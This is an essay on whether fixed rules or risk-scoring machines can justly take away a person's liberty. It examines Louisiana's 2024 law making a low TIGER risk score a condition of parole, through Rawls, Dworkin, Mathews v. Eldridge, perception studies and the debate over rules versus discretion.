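# Can a rule or a machine justly take away a person's liberty? Procedural fairness, human discretion and the right to an explanation

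## Decisions that take away liberty, and who or what makes them

A liberty-removing decision is an official decision that confines a person or keeps them confined, such as when a judge refuses bail or passes a prison sentence, an immigration officer orders detention, or a parole board declines to release a prisoner early under supervision. The decision-subject is the person whose liberty is affected. Officials now often consult a risk score when making these decisions. The score is a number or band that estimates, from recorded facts, how likely someone is to reoffend or miss court. In 2024, a new parole law in the US state of Louisiana went further by making a low-risk score a condition of early release, so a prisoner with a moderate or high score stays in prison regardless of their other circumstances. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica, which investigated the law with Verite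 News in 2025, that no other state uses scores to automatically rule out early release for large parts of its prison population.

### Louisiana's parole law and the TIGER score

Under the old law, a three-member panel of Louisiana's Committee on Parole could release a prisoner by two votes to one if he met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating. A prisoner who missed a condition could still be released by a unanimous vote. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 11* (2024) kept most of the conditions but requires a unanimous vote for every release and allows parole only for someone who meets all of them: three years without a major disciplinary offence, a hundred hours of pre-release classes where the prison offers them, drug treatment where it applies, a literacy, education or job-skills course, and "a low-risk level designation determined by a validated risk assessment instrument".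 The rule took effect on 1 August 2024, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024), and it survived the 2025 amendments to the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the section of the state code that governs parole. The text limits who may receive parole, not who may have a hearing, but in practice prison officials cancel an ineligible prisoner's hearing, presumably because the panel could not grant him parole.

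The tool in use is called TIGER, for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it about a decade ago, with federal money, to work out which prisoners needed which classes, counselling or treatment. According to the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance, an award it made in 2017 was meant to pair the score with an individual re-entry plan and help a thousand people of moderate to high risk. Prisoners in those same risk bands now lose parole. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped to create the tool, told ProPublica that its whole purpose was to slow the "revolving door" of release and return. Governor Jeff Landry also complained of the revolving door when he called for the new law.

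LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) presented the TIGER score as a guide to who should and should not get parole, and the board had been consulting it since 2018. In 2021 the developers claimed that TIGER was at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the earlier thirteen-question form. They drew on fifteen years of records about more than 100,000 released prisoners, but the accuracy figures are their own and do not come from an outside check. In 2024 the legislature added a rule that nothing could outweigh the score.

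Tim Reling, a researcher on the project, said in 2021 that the team was testing new versions for men and women with logistic regression, and the score in use probably works in a similar way. Logistic regression gives each recorded fact a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

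Here each *x* is a fact about the prisoner, such as his age at first arrest, and each *b* is a weight that the computer fits to what happened to past prisoners. The result is a number, and someone still has to divide the range of numbers into bands. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, point out that moving a cut-off to wrongly flag fewer people means missing more people who should have been flagged, and vice versa.

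The inputs ProPublica lists come mostly from a prisoner's past: his crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. None of them reflects what he has done in prison to change. But the state's parole regulation, reprinted on the legal site Justia, describes the instrument as having both static factors and "dynamic" ones, which can change, so it is safer to call the inputs mostly unchangeable than wholly unchangeable.

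Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind, in a wheelchair and more than halfway through a twenty-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record, and he had a parole hearing set for September 2024. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to him that he was no longer eligible because his score on TIGER, a risk assessment tool, put him at moderate risk. Past parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and decades earlier, while on parole for a 1994 drug conviction, he had drunk alcohol and stayed out after curfew. Officials told him he could do nothing to change the score.

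Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record, including two revocations of parole, but he came before the board in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addictions and noted that he took classes even after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member, Alvin Roche', asked Allen whether the instrument might be wrong about him, and Allen said that it was. The board voted unanimously to release him, and nearly four years later he was driving a truck full time and had not broken the terms of his parole. His success doesn't prove the score wrong, since many people with a moderate rating can be expected to do well. But the hearing let him give the board facts that the score had left out.

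That is what Alexander lost. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *Parole Decisions* (2024), a policy dated seven weeks after the new rule took effect, promises "every eligible inmate meaningful consideration for parole" and lists the risk score last among eight things to weigh. But the promise covers only eligible inmates, and the score can now make an inmate ineligible. A state guide for prisoners, the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Parole In Louisiana* (2026), still advises them to show the Committee through therapy and hard work that they are a low risk. That is sound advice for a prisoner who will face a panel, but it does little for one whose score keeps him from a hearing.

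About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, though some could not have applied for parole anyway. In the rule's first four and a half months, at least 70 prisoners lost a hearing because of their score. The overall drop in paroles is much larger. In January 2026 ProPublica counted 185 prisoners paroled in Landry's two years as governor, down from 858 in the two years before.

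The score rule probably explains a good deal less of that drop than the two totals suggest. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, replied that a 2017 law had widened eligibility and produced a wave of easier cases, which has now passed, leaving more prisoners with violent or sexual offences. The dates partly support him, because Landry's two years began seven months before the score rule did. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from about 48% to about 26%. The score rule affects the number of hearings. Had the board held as many as before and granted parole at the new, lower rate, it would have freed about 460 people, and the total would still have dropped by almost half. Other changes must explain that part: the unanimous vote, perhaps harder cases, and a board on which Landry had by then appointed five of the seven members.

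The law's supporters gave two main reasons for it. Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, said that so many unrealistic petitions reached the board that the most deserving prisoners had to wait. ProPublica answered that the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016, which weakens his point but does not refute it, since a queue can grow while a board hears fewer cases. Landry said that early release was a slap in the face to victims and that the people who got it came "back into the system again and again". But the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts returns to custody among parolees at about 23% over five years; the rate for people who served their full sentences is nearly twice that. The gap suggests that the board, with discretion and a score to consult, was choosing fairly well. It does not show that parole makes people safer, because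 the board chose whom to release.

Some legal scholars think the law is unconstitutional because it makes punishment harsher after the fact, but news outlets do not seem to have reported any court challenge to the score rule itself as of early October 2026.

### What officials decide, and how

Liberty-removing decisions answer different sorts of question, and an argument that works for one sort may fail for another.

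When judges sentence someone, they decide what that person deserves, and no later event can show that seven years was right and five wrong. Bail and parole decisions depend mainly on predictions of what someone will do. Those predictions can be checked only for people who are released, because nobody learns what a detained person would have done outside. By contrast, when a clerk calculates a release date from a sentence and the time served, there is a correct date, and anyone with the file can check it. Officials still get it wrong, as former Louisiana prisoners alleged in a suit that Law360's *Inmates Sue La. DOC Over Systemic Overdetention* (2026) describes.

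Real decisions mix desert and prediction. Under Louisiana's parole policy, panels consider the brutality of the crime, which bears on desert, and treat it as a sign of continuing danger, which is a prediction. A score can help only with the prediction.

There are also several ways to make these decisions. One is a fixed rule, which settles the outcome once certain listed facts are present, whatever else is true of the case. Louisiana passed a simple one in the same session. It denies parole to almost everyone imprisoned for a crime committed after 1 August 2024, so applying it mostly means checking the date of the crime.

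Human discretion is an official's authority to choose between outcomes for reasons that no rule has fixed in advance. Louisiana's parole panels still have it over the prisoners who reach them, and their members use it unevenly. The board assigns members to cases at random, yet two of Landry's appointees voted for release in about 21% of their cases, while the chair, Sheryl Ranatza, voted for it at nearly twice that rate. Tyrone Charles, thirty years into a fifty-year sentence for armed robbery, lost his parole in July 2025 by a single vote. Steve Prator, who cast that vote, had been the police chief whose detectives investigated the robbery.

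Between 2018 and 2024, Louisiana combined a risk score with human review, meaning that parole board members saw the score and could depart from it. How far they departed from it varied widely. Some refused to parole anyone above low risk, treating the score almost as a rule. Tony Marabella, a former judge, cared more about what a prisoner had accomplished.

In an automated decision, the system's output determines the outcome and no human judges the individual case. The decision about Alexander was automated in this sense. People chose the instrument, the cut-off and the law, but nobody considered his case and decided that he should not have parole.

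TIGER as now used is therefore both a machine and a rule. The machine is the statistical model that assigns a prisoner to a band based on facts about them, and the rule is the line of statute that attaches a consequence to the band. Either can exist without the other. The model ran for six years without such a rule, and the requirement of three clean years keeps people in prison without a model. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, objects that a score which counts past employment makes poor people less eligible for parole than richer ones. A different model could meet that objection, and the corrections secretary could approve one without new legislation because the statute does not name TIGER. Keith Jones, a former board member, asked why the state should have a parole board at all if a score can take away its authority. His question is about the rule, so improving the model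 would not answer it.

The automation also applies only to refusals. A moderate score is enough to refuse parole, but a prisoner with a low score still needs a panel's unanimous vote at a hearing. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026) write in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* that the governor has largely ceded the board's power to an algorithm. More exactly, the board has lost much of its power to grant parole but can still refuse it as before.

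### A hundred people in one risk band

Suppose that 40 of the hundred prisoners in one band would reoffend if the state released them. (This figure comes from an illustration in ProPublica's reporting and is not TIGER's measured rate.) Suppose too that the score is calibrated, meaning that about x per cent of people given a risk of x per cent do what was predicted. The score is then exactly right about this group.

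A decision to detain or release someone can be wrong in two ways. A false detention confines someone who would have done no harm if free, or who did not deserve confinement. A false release frees someone who then does the harm that detention should have prevented. In the last row below, a hypothetical panel can tell the prisoners apart to some extent and releases fifty, of whom ten reoffend.

| Policy for the 100 | False detentions | False releases |
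|---|---|---|
| Hold everyone | 60 | 0 |
| Release everyone | 0 | 40 |
| Imagined panel: release 50, hold 50 | 20 | 10 |

If 40 of every 100 people in a risk band would reoffend, a rule that detains the whole band detains 60 who would have done no harm, even if the score has no error. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If one false release does harm *R* and one false detention does harm *D*, detaining everyone is better than releasing everyone only when 40*R* is greater than 60*D*, that is, when a false release is more than one and a half times as bad as a false detention. In a band where only 10 in 100 would reoffend, it would have to be more than nine times as bad. Setting a cut-off commits the state to some such ratio, even if no one has thought about it.

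The count is crude because Louisiana State University's account measures recidivism by return to prison. A parolee can go back for breaking a curfew, so some of the 40 may never have hurt anyone. The two mistakes also differ in how visible they are. A parolee who commits a violent crime makes the news, and Leah Wang of the Prison Policy Initiative, a research group, attributes the falling parole rates in more than two dozen states partly to boards' fear of that. The 60 stay in prison, and nobody can identify them. Allen is a rare case because the present rule would have held him, yet his life outside is on record.

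A supporter of the law might deny that any of the 60 is a mistake, because courts gave these men their sentences and the state does no wrong by holding a man to the end of a term he deserves. That may be right, but the same argument applies to prisoners with low scores, and the law still allows them a hearing. Someone could hold that every prisoner deserves the full term and that the state may show mercy where it is safe. The score would then determine who may ask for mercy, and the 60 would still be people whom the state could safely have released.

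Risk scores can also help people get out of prison. Ed Shihadeh, the sociologist who built TIGER with Nordyke, said that under the older and weaker tool almost no one got out, including people who posed little or no risk. Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years, in part because TIGER rated him low risk. If a score can identify men like Givens when a cautious board cannot, then discarding it also keeps people in prison. We therefore have to ask separately when it is just to let a rule or a machine decide that a person will stay locked up, and when refusing a more reliable machine wrongs the person it would have set free.

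## Whether a fair procedure is more than an accurate one

Procedural fairness concerns how officials reach a decision rather than whether the decision is right. In Louisiana, Alonzo Allen told a parole board that his moderate risk score was wrong about him, while Calvin Alexander, who had the same rating under a later law, never got a hearing. If a hearing would have freed Alexander, he could complain that the state kept him in prison when it would have released him had it known more. If the board would have listened to him and refused him anyway, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether he still lost something the state owed him.

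### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), sorted procedures by whether there is a standard for the right result independent of the procedure and, if so, whether any procedure is sure to meet it. Solum's *Procedural Justice* (2004) builds a theory of fair civil litigation starting from the same distinctions.

Perfect procedural justice has a separate standard for the right result and a sure way of meeting it. In Rawls's example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses first. The right result is equal shares, and the cutter has reason to cut evenly because he gets the piece that is left. Imperfect procedural justice has a standard but no sure way of meeting it. A criminal court, for example, should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules about evidence will always produce that result.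 Pure procedural justice has no separate standard. If people make a series of fair bets, the money they hold at the end is fairly theirs, however it is distributed.

Bail and parole decisions, like trials, are imperfect procedures, but the standard for a correct decision is harder to pin down. The standard might be to detain exactly those people who would do harm if free. Even a perfectly calibrated score will often fail to do that, as in the example of the hundred prisoners. Or the standard might be to detain everyone whose risk is above a certain line, which a good score could get right in nearly every case. A claim that a tool is accurate means little until we know which standard it has met, and if it has met only the easier second one, someone still has to justify the choice of line.

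Sentencing is a harder case. If a sentence is right only because a fair hearing produced it, then sentencing is partly a pure procedure, and a machine that skips the hearing has no independent correct answer to match. It might predict what the judge would have decided, but that isn't enough to justify the sentence, just as a casino can't justly take a man's money merely because he would have lost it if he had played. Still, most people think some sentences are far too long whoever passes them, so a fair hearing can't make every sentence fair.

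Solum points out that a compass and some geometry would divide a cake more evenly than having one person cut and the other choose. We may like the usual rule because it gets close to equal shares with little fuss, or because the cutter took part and so has no complaint about her share. People defend legal procedures on all of these grounds: that they are accurate, that they balance accuracy and cost well, and that they let the affected person take part.

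### Procedure as a means to the right result

On the instrumental view, procedures matter only because of the results they produce. A fair hearing is little comfort to someone who receives an unjust sentence, and nobody would want a safeguard that reliably made decisions worse. Lawyers, rules of evidence and appeals still matter on this view because they help courts reach the right results, and one procedure is fairer than another to the extent that it gets more cases right.

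Accuracy can't be all that counts, even here. Solum imagines a court system that never makes a mistake but requires everyone with a dispute to spend their whole life establishing the facts. Nobody would call that fair. So the instrumental view becomes a view about balance, on which a procedure should be made more accurate only if the gain is worth the time and money it takes. Henry Friendly, an American judge whom Solum quotes, warned that the deserving will probably pay for protecting people who turn out to be undeserving. In a prison system, the money spent on extra hearings might otherwise have paid for drug treatment.

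The instrumental view doesn't automatically favour machines. A defender of hearings can accept it and still argue that hearings bring in facts that scores miss, as Allen's did. But this defence fails if someone builds a score that includes those facts and outperforms the panel.

### Dworkin on the harm of injustice

In *A Matter of Principle*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1985) looked for a position between a right to the most accurate procedure possible and no procedural rights at all. Suppose juries of twenty-five were slightly more accurate than juries of twelve, but much more expensive. If the state keeps juries of twelve, some innocent people will go to prison whom the larger juries would have acquitted. Has the state wronged everyone it tries?

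Dworkin imagines a society whose officials may never convict someone they know to be innocent, whatever the benefit, but who choose trial rules by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, weighing the suffering of people wrongly convicted against the savings to everyone else. These two policies are logically consistent, but Dworkin thinks they are morally inconsistent, and he explains why by distinguishing two harms.

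Bare harm is the pain, lost liberty and spoiled plans that punishment brings, whether or not the person deserves it. Moral harm is the further injury of suffering an injustice. Dworkin takes moral harm to be objective, so it occurs even if nobody discovers the mistake, and the victim's anger adds only to the bare harm. The two can differ greatly in size. When a community executes an old, sick man for a treason he didn't commit, the bare harm might be small because he had little life left, but the moral harm is very great.

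A society that refuses to frame an innocent person, even when doing so would bring a net benefit, must think that moral harm matters. Yet its cost-benefit analysis leaves out moral harm and counts only suffering and frustrated wishes. To be consistent, the society would have to hold that framing a man does him a grave moral injury but convicting him by mistake does him none, which is implausible. A sceptic might deny that the wrongly convicted man is worse off than a guilty man serving the same term. Dworkin replies that we could say instead that the injustice makes the world worse, and the argument would be much the same.

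Insisting on the most accurate trials possible would mean putting the avoidance of moral harm before everything else. A state could then never build a road while there was still a trial it could improve. People don't run their own lives that way. They risk being cheated for fairly modest gains when they sign contracts and trust friends.

This answer faces a serious objection. If we would not frame one innocent man to prevent a hundred armed robberies, why may we adopt a cheaper trial rule that will convict one more innocent man for no greater gain? To show that framing is worse than a mistake, Dworkin relies on two principles of fair play. The government may not deliberately impose a much greater risk of moral harm on one citizen than on others. And once it has openly adopted a rule that treats everyone as equals, applying the rule to a particular person is not a fresh decision against him,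 just as it is fair to hold people to a coin toss they agreed to. Framing someone means picking a victim, whereas a rule about jury size is made before anyone knows who will stand trial.

Dworkin argues that people have a right to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its proper weight. A court that decided criminal cases by flipping a coin would plainly violate this right. In less obvious cases reasonable people disagree about the proper weight, so he adds a right to consistency, which requires the state to give the risk of injustice the same weight in one person's case as in the rest of its law. He thinks that cutting juries from twelve to six for the gravest charges would violate this second right because the law has long treated that level of protection as central, even though the number twelve was probably an accident of history.

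Both rights require the state to give injustice a certain weight, not to reach a certain percentage of correct verdicts. A state can reject a very expensive improvement in accuracy and still take injustice seriously, but if it rejects a free one, it shows that it hardly cares. This difference will matter when the improvement is a machine.

Dworkin was writing mainly about trials, and his argument applies less well to Louisiana's parole rule. He thinks it fair to let a majority choose how much risk to run because anyone might end up on trial. He admits that this is never quite true, and says that a majority's decision becomes suspect when the extra risk to particular people is great. When Louisiana's legislature made a low score a condition of parole, thousands of people were already in prison with moderate or high scores, and the legislators who voted for the rule ran almost no risk of suffering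 from its mistakes. By Dworkin's standard, that looks like a real defect. But nearly every law about prisoners would share it, so a supporter of the rule could answer that the standard is too strict.

It is also unclear how much moral harm refusing parole does. Dworkin contrasts building an unwise road, which violates nobody's rights, with wrongly stopping someone's benefits. Once the legislature has decided who qualifies for a benefit, a person who qualifies and doesn't get it suffers an injustice. Someone awaiting trial, whom no court has convicted, surely has at least as strong a claim to liberty as a claimant has to a payment. A prisoner who is in fact low risk, but whom the tool rates as moderate, has likewise lost a chance that the law meant him to have. A prisoner whose rating is correct can't complain that the law was misapplied, so he has to argue that the law itself is unjust.

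### The balancing test in Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts weigh three factors to decide how much procedure a person should get. The Supreme Court set them out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), where it had to decide whether the government could stop a person's social security benefits without first holding an evidentiary hearing. The factors are the private interest at stake; the risk of wrongly taking it away under the present procedure, together with the probable value of any extra safeguard; and the government's interest, including the money and work the safeguard would require. The Court noted that the money for more hearings would come from funds for other claimants, and decided that the Constitution did not require such a hearing before the payments stopped.

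Commentators often treat the factors as a cost-benefit sum, although the Court gave no equation. Let *V* be the value of what the person stands to lose, *p* the chance of a wrongful loss without the safeguard, *q* the chance with it, and *C* the cost of the safeguard in each case. On this reading, the state owes the person the safeguard when

$$(p - q)\,V > C$$

Suppose officials refuse parole to 1,000 prisoners a year on their files alone, and 150 of those refusals are mistakes. Giving each prisoner a $2,000 hearing would reduce the mistakes to 100. The hearings would cost $2 million and prevent 50 wrongful refusals, or $40,000 for each one prevented. If a wrongful refusal means an extra year in prison, the prisoners should get hearings only if a year of freedom is worth more than $40,000. If the hearings prevented only ten mistakes, the figure would be $200,000. If they prevented 50 and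 the state saved $25,000 for each year of needless imprisonment avoided, the net cost of preventing a mistake would fall from $40,000 to $15,000.

The sum is useful because it forces both sides to say how many errors they think a hearing prevents. But Dworkin objects that it omits moral harm if the Court meant *V* to cover only bare harm, such as the prisoner's lost wages, misery and lost time with his family. He accepts that all three factors are relevant and doesn't say that the Court reached the wrong result. He gives no way of turning moral harm into dollars, so a judge who agreed with him would know to increase *V* but not by how much.

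The Court's test also makes wrongful releases easy to overlook, because its second factor covers only the wrongful loss of a private interest. If hearings freed some dangerous people by mistake, that harm would have to count as part of the government's interest. In the example above, 950 of the 1,000 prisoners get the same result with a hearing as without one, so their hearings add $1.9 million to the cost and nothing to the benefit. Anyone who thinks those hearings were worth something rejects the instrumental view.

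### Being heard when it changes nothing

Several legal theorists think a fair procedure is more than an accurate one. Lon Fuller, in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), argued that adjudication differs from other processes in letting the affected person take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in his favour. Jerry Mashaw, in *Administrative Due Process* (1981), started from the common experience that losing is different from being treated unfairly, and looked for a theory of due process based on dignity. Jeremy Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), connected hearings to the nature of law. Officials dealing with a dangerous animal or a derelict building only have to decide what to do about it, but a person has her own view of the rule and her conduct, and Waldron thinks that governing her by law includes paying attention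 to that view.

On this account, the state owes Alexander a hearing whether or not it would have helped him. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, whom Dworkin quotes, wrote that "to be a person, rather than a thing, is at least to be consulted".

Dworkin found this argument attractive but underdeveloped. If the point is that people hate faceless decisions, then the harm is bare harm, which can be weighed with other costs and benefits. If the point is that such decisions fail to treat someone as a person, then the argument assumes what it was meant to show. Tribe adds that decisions about individuals tend to rest on beliefs about them in particular. But a belief about someone seems to wrong them only when it is false, which makes the complaint one about accuracy.

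But Dworkin ends with a case that the instrumental view cannot easily explain. The state punishes a man without trial for a crime we are certain he committed. There is no risk of error, yet he still seems to have suffered an injustice. Dworkin suggests that people must have a say before the state officially reaches a conclusion that discredits them morally. He leaves open what the moral harm consists in.

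If that suggestion is right, it matters what a decision to take away someone's liberty implies about them. A conviction plainly discredits the person convicted. A risk score might not, if it means only that people with similar records often reoffend, much as an insurer may charge a young driver more without accusing him of anything. But a parole board that calls a man too dangerous to release is making a claim about him, and I doubt many prisoners would take it as merely statistical.

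Solum argues instead that people must have a chance to take part in a legal decision before it can have legitimate authority over what they do next. He has civil cases in mind, where a court declares the parties' rights and expects them to act accordingly, and he notes that criminal courts coerce defendants by force. His argument therefore applies more easily to a parolee who must keep a curfew than to a prisoner behind a locked door. But it would be odd if the prisoner, whom the state treats more harshly, had the weaker claim to a hearing.

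### An oracle against a hearing

To separate accuracy from participation, imagine choosing between a careful hearing that is right 90 times in 100 about whether a person would reoffend and an oracle that is right 99 times in 100 but hears nobody. Louisiana's score is far less accurate than the oracle, even by its developers' account. But if hearings matter only as a way of finding the truth, nobody should object to replacing them with the oracle.

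For every 1,000 people, the oracle makes 10 mistakes and the hearing makes 100. On the instrumental view, the oracle is better unless its mistakes are much worse. Suppose all 10 are false detentions, while the hearing produces 5 false detentions and 95 false releases. The hearing then protects harmless people better, but it is better overall only if a false detention is more than nineteen times as bad as a false release. Someone who takes the criminal standard of proof seriously might accept a ratio like that for convictions. As Dworkin notes, requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt is a deliberate choice to give up some accuracy to avoid the worse mistake.

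Suppose now that the oracle and the hearing make similar kinds of mistakes. At least 890 of the 1,000 people get the same result either way, so the only difference for them is whether anyone listened. The oracle wrongs all 1,000 a little on the dignity view, while the hearing gives 90 more of them the wrong result. If we may add these wrongs together, the hearing is better only when a mistaken result is less than about eleven times as bad as going unheard. That might be true when the mistake means a night in a cell, but it is very hard to believe when it means five years in prison.

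A defender of dignity can refuse to add up the wrongs, since a right to be heard isn't supposed to give way whenever the total goes against it. But the state would then have to tell a harmless woman, whom the hearing sent to prison and the oracle would have freed, that it locked her up out of respect for her. She could fairly answer that she would rather have had her freedom than that respect. Harmless people whom the oracle imprisons also have a complaint, because they know it is wrong about them and can find nobody who will listen, but there are far fewer of them.

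Adding a hearing to an accurate oracle can create more errors than it corrects. Suppose that the oracle detains 500 people, 5 of them wrongly, and that all 500 then get a hearing that errs in about a tenth of cases, independently of the oracle's mistakes. The hearing would free four or five of the people wrongly held, along with about 50 of those rightly held. To avoid freeing so many people who were rightly held, the listener would have to defer to the oracle almost always, and a hearing that can hardly ever change the result begins to look like a formality. Fuller's kind of participation, in which a person argues for a decision in his favour, requires a listener whom those arguments could persuade.

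The dignity view is more plausible as a claim about what the state owes people in addition to an accurate decision. A state that used the oracle could still tell each person what it had decided, let her put her account on record, and hear her on matters the oracle doesn't settle, such as the conditions of her release. It could also hear objections to the oracle itself. None of this would make its decisions less accurate, so the state would need some other reason to leave it out. When accuracy and a hearing do conflict, and years of someone's life depend on the result, accuracy matters more.

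### What people perceive as fair

Psychologists study procedural justice too, but they usually measure whether people feel a process was fair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, used these methods to study automated decisions. They interviewed 19 people in a British city about fictional cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan or a promotion, set a high price for car insurance, moved a passenger off a flight or frozen a bank account. Several participants found the process impersonal, and one complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". Others didn't mind, and one called an accurate inference "statistically fair".

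The team then ran two online experiments to test whether the style of explanation affected how fair people thought a decision was. In the first, 325 people were split into five groups of 65. Four groups each saw one style of explanation, and the fifth saw none. Style made little difference. In the second, 65 people compared several styles for the same case, and style made a clear difference. They judged a decision less fair when the explanation pointed to a similar past customer than when it showed what would have changed the result. So people who see only one explanation, as most prisoners would, may accept a style they would find less fair if they could compare it with others.

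No case in the study involved detention, and no participant stood to lose anything. The study also can't show whether people value being heard. The researchers dropped a standard question about whether a person could express her views, partly because it made little sense for a computer's decision.

Simmons (2018) came closer to the subject in *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System*. He gave 600 people a hypothetical bail hearing in which a judge consulted a predictive algorithm, and found that people were likely to accept the algorithm if it met certain criteria. However, the study did not test an automated decision, and its participants were members of the public. Simmons expects defendants to be warier, because an algorithm may not seem neutral to them and gives them little chance to take part.

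People may want reasons from a machine as much as from a judge. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, showed two groups of 200 people bail cases from Florida in which the adviser or decision-maker was described as either a human or an AI system. People expected both to justify their decisions and blamed both to a similar degree, though they gave the humans more responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task. The study measured judgments of responsibility, not fairness, so it supports only the point about reasons.

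The most direct comparison of human and machine judges is *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia. In two experiments, people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could interpret. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the machine's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that only a human can listen. If so, some of the apparent public support for the dignity view comes from worry about mistakes.

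All these answers come from 2022 or earlier, before most people had talked much to an AI system, and attitudes may have moved in either direction since.

Better surveys would still not establish which procedures are fair. A prisoner may leave a hearing satisfied because the panel was polite, without knowing that its members had made up their minds beforehand. Another may feel cheated by a panel that did everything right. On Dworkin's account, only the first has suffered a moral harm. Binns and colleagues worry that a style of explanation could make decisions seem more just by playing on people's biases. A prison system that chose its procedures by how fair they felt would have a reason to look for such a style. Perceptions still matter, because resentment is itself a harm and people may be less willing to obey a system they think unfair. But these are effects of a procedure and should be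 weighed with its other benefits and harms.

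## Fixed rules and human discretion

A hearing can free someone only if the person who listens has authority to act on what they hear. Louisiana's legislature took that authority away from its parole board for every prisoner whose risk score is above low. An old argument for doing this is that officials use discretion differently and some use it badly. An equally old objection is that an official who follows a rule will sometimes do something its makers would have regretted.

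### Why general laws go wrong

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book V, chapter 10), Aristotle asks how equity can be good if it departs from the law and the law is just. He answers that laws are general, and that on some subjects no general statement is always right. A sensible lawmaker writes for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong, and nobody is to blame for this because human affairs vary too much. When a law's wording covers a case the lawmaker didn't foresee, the judge should decide it as the lawmaker would have done if he had been there. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

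Aristotle's advice lets a judge fill in what the lawmaker left out, but not overrule the lawmaker. Calvin Alexander, who lost his parole hearing because of his score, was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. Louisiana's legislators may never have pictured such a man, but they had repealed a power that let a unanimous board release a prisoner who missed a condition. An official following Aristotle would have to decide whether they meant to refuse men like Alexander or only wanted to stop boards from being lax, and two honest officials could easily disagree about that.

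The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that the problem goes beyond unforeseen cases. Every rule has a purpose, but whether it applies depends on some fact that usually goes with that purpose. A restaurant might ban dogs because they tend to annoy the diners. The ban is over-inclusive, since it keeps out a guide dog that would bother nobody, and under-inclusive, since it lets in a man who shouts into his phone. It is a rule only if the staff enforce it against the guide dog too. If they let in every quiet dog, they are really applying a standard, "nothing that annoys the diners".

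A fixed rule for pretrial detention can jail people who would have come to court and still miss many who won't. Suppose a county requires judges to detain every defendant who has missed a court date in the past three years, so that defendants appear for trial. Of 1,000 defendants, 200 have missed a date, and 70 of those would miss another. The rule also detains the other 130, who would have appeared. Of the 800 people it releases, 90 fail to appear. The rule prevents 70 of the 160 absences that would occur without it.

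The county could add exceptions for people who were in hospital on the day, people who were at a funeral, and so on. Each exception would free some of the 130 and make the rule longer. An exception for anyone with "a good reason" would cover all of these cases, but someone would have to judge which reasons are good, so the county would again be applying a standard instead of a rule.

Discretion does not automatically repair the damage either. Suppose judges may release any of the 200 people and choose 100, of whom 68 appear for trial and 32 do not. If the 100 had been chosen at random, about 65 would have appeared and 35 would not, so the judges' attention to each person led to only about three more appearances.

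Schauer gives reasons for an official to obey a rule even when it plainly fails to serve its purpose. One is that people can rely on rules when they plan, and another is that rules divide up power. If officials may depart from a rule whenever it gives the wrong answer, they must judge when it does, and a bad official may be just as confident as a good one. A legislature that distrusts its judges therefore has reason to forbid all departures, including correct ones. Schauer is more cautious about equal treatment. A rule treats everyone who shares the fact it specifies alike, including people who differ in ways that matter. But it does give two defendants with the same record the same result, whichever judge they get.

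These reasons aren't equally strong for every detention rule. A prisoner who needs three years without a major disciplinary offence knows what he has to do and that doing it will satisfy that condition. A rule that depends on his age at first arrest doesn't help him plan, because he can't change it. Such a rule can still restrain officials and make their decisions uniform, so a defence of a rule like Louisiana's has to rest mainly on those two benefits.

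### Mandatory death and mandatory prison

In 1972 the US Supreme Court halted executions in *Furman v. Georgia*, largely because juries had almost no guidance in deciding whom to sentence to death. North Carolina responded by making the death sentence mandatory for first-degree murder. The Court struck that law down in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976).

Four men took part in a robbery in which a shop cashier died. James Woodson, who waited in the car, received a death sentence. One of the men who went into the shop testified for the prosecution, pleaded guilty to lesser crimes and went to prison. Even under the mandatory law, prosecutors had discretion over whom to charge and with what.

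The three justices who wrote the leading opinion noticed a similar pattern among American juries, which, when death was automatic, had often refused to convict people they thought should live. The old mandatory laws had therefore pushed discretion into the verdict, where nobody could guide or review it. The justices also thought that a death sentence requires considering the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. Justice Antonin Scalia later complained that the Court was demanding both less discretion and more. States have largely met both demands by using rules to narrow the group who may face execution, while leaving the jury free to spare anyone in it.

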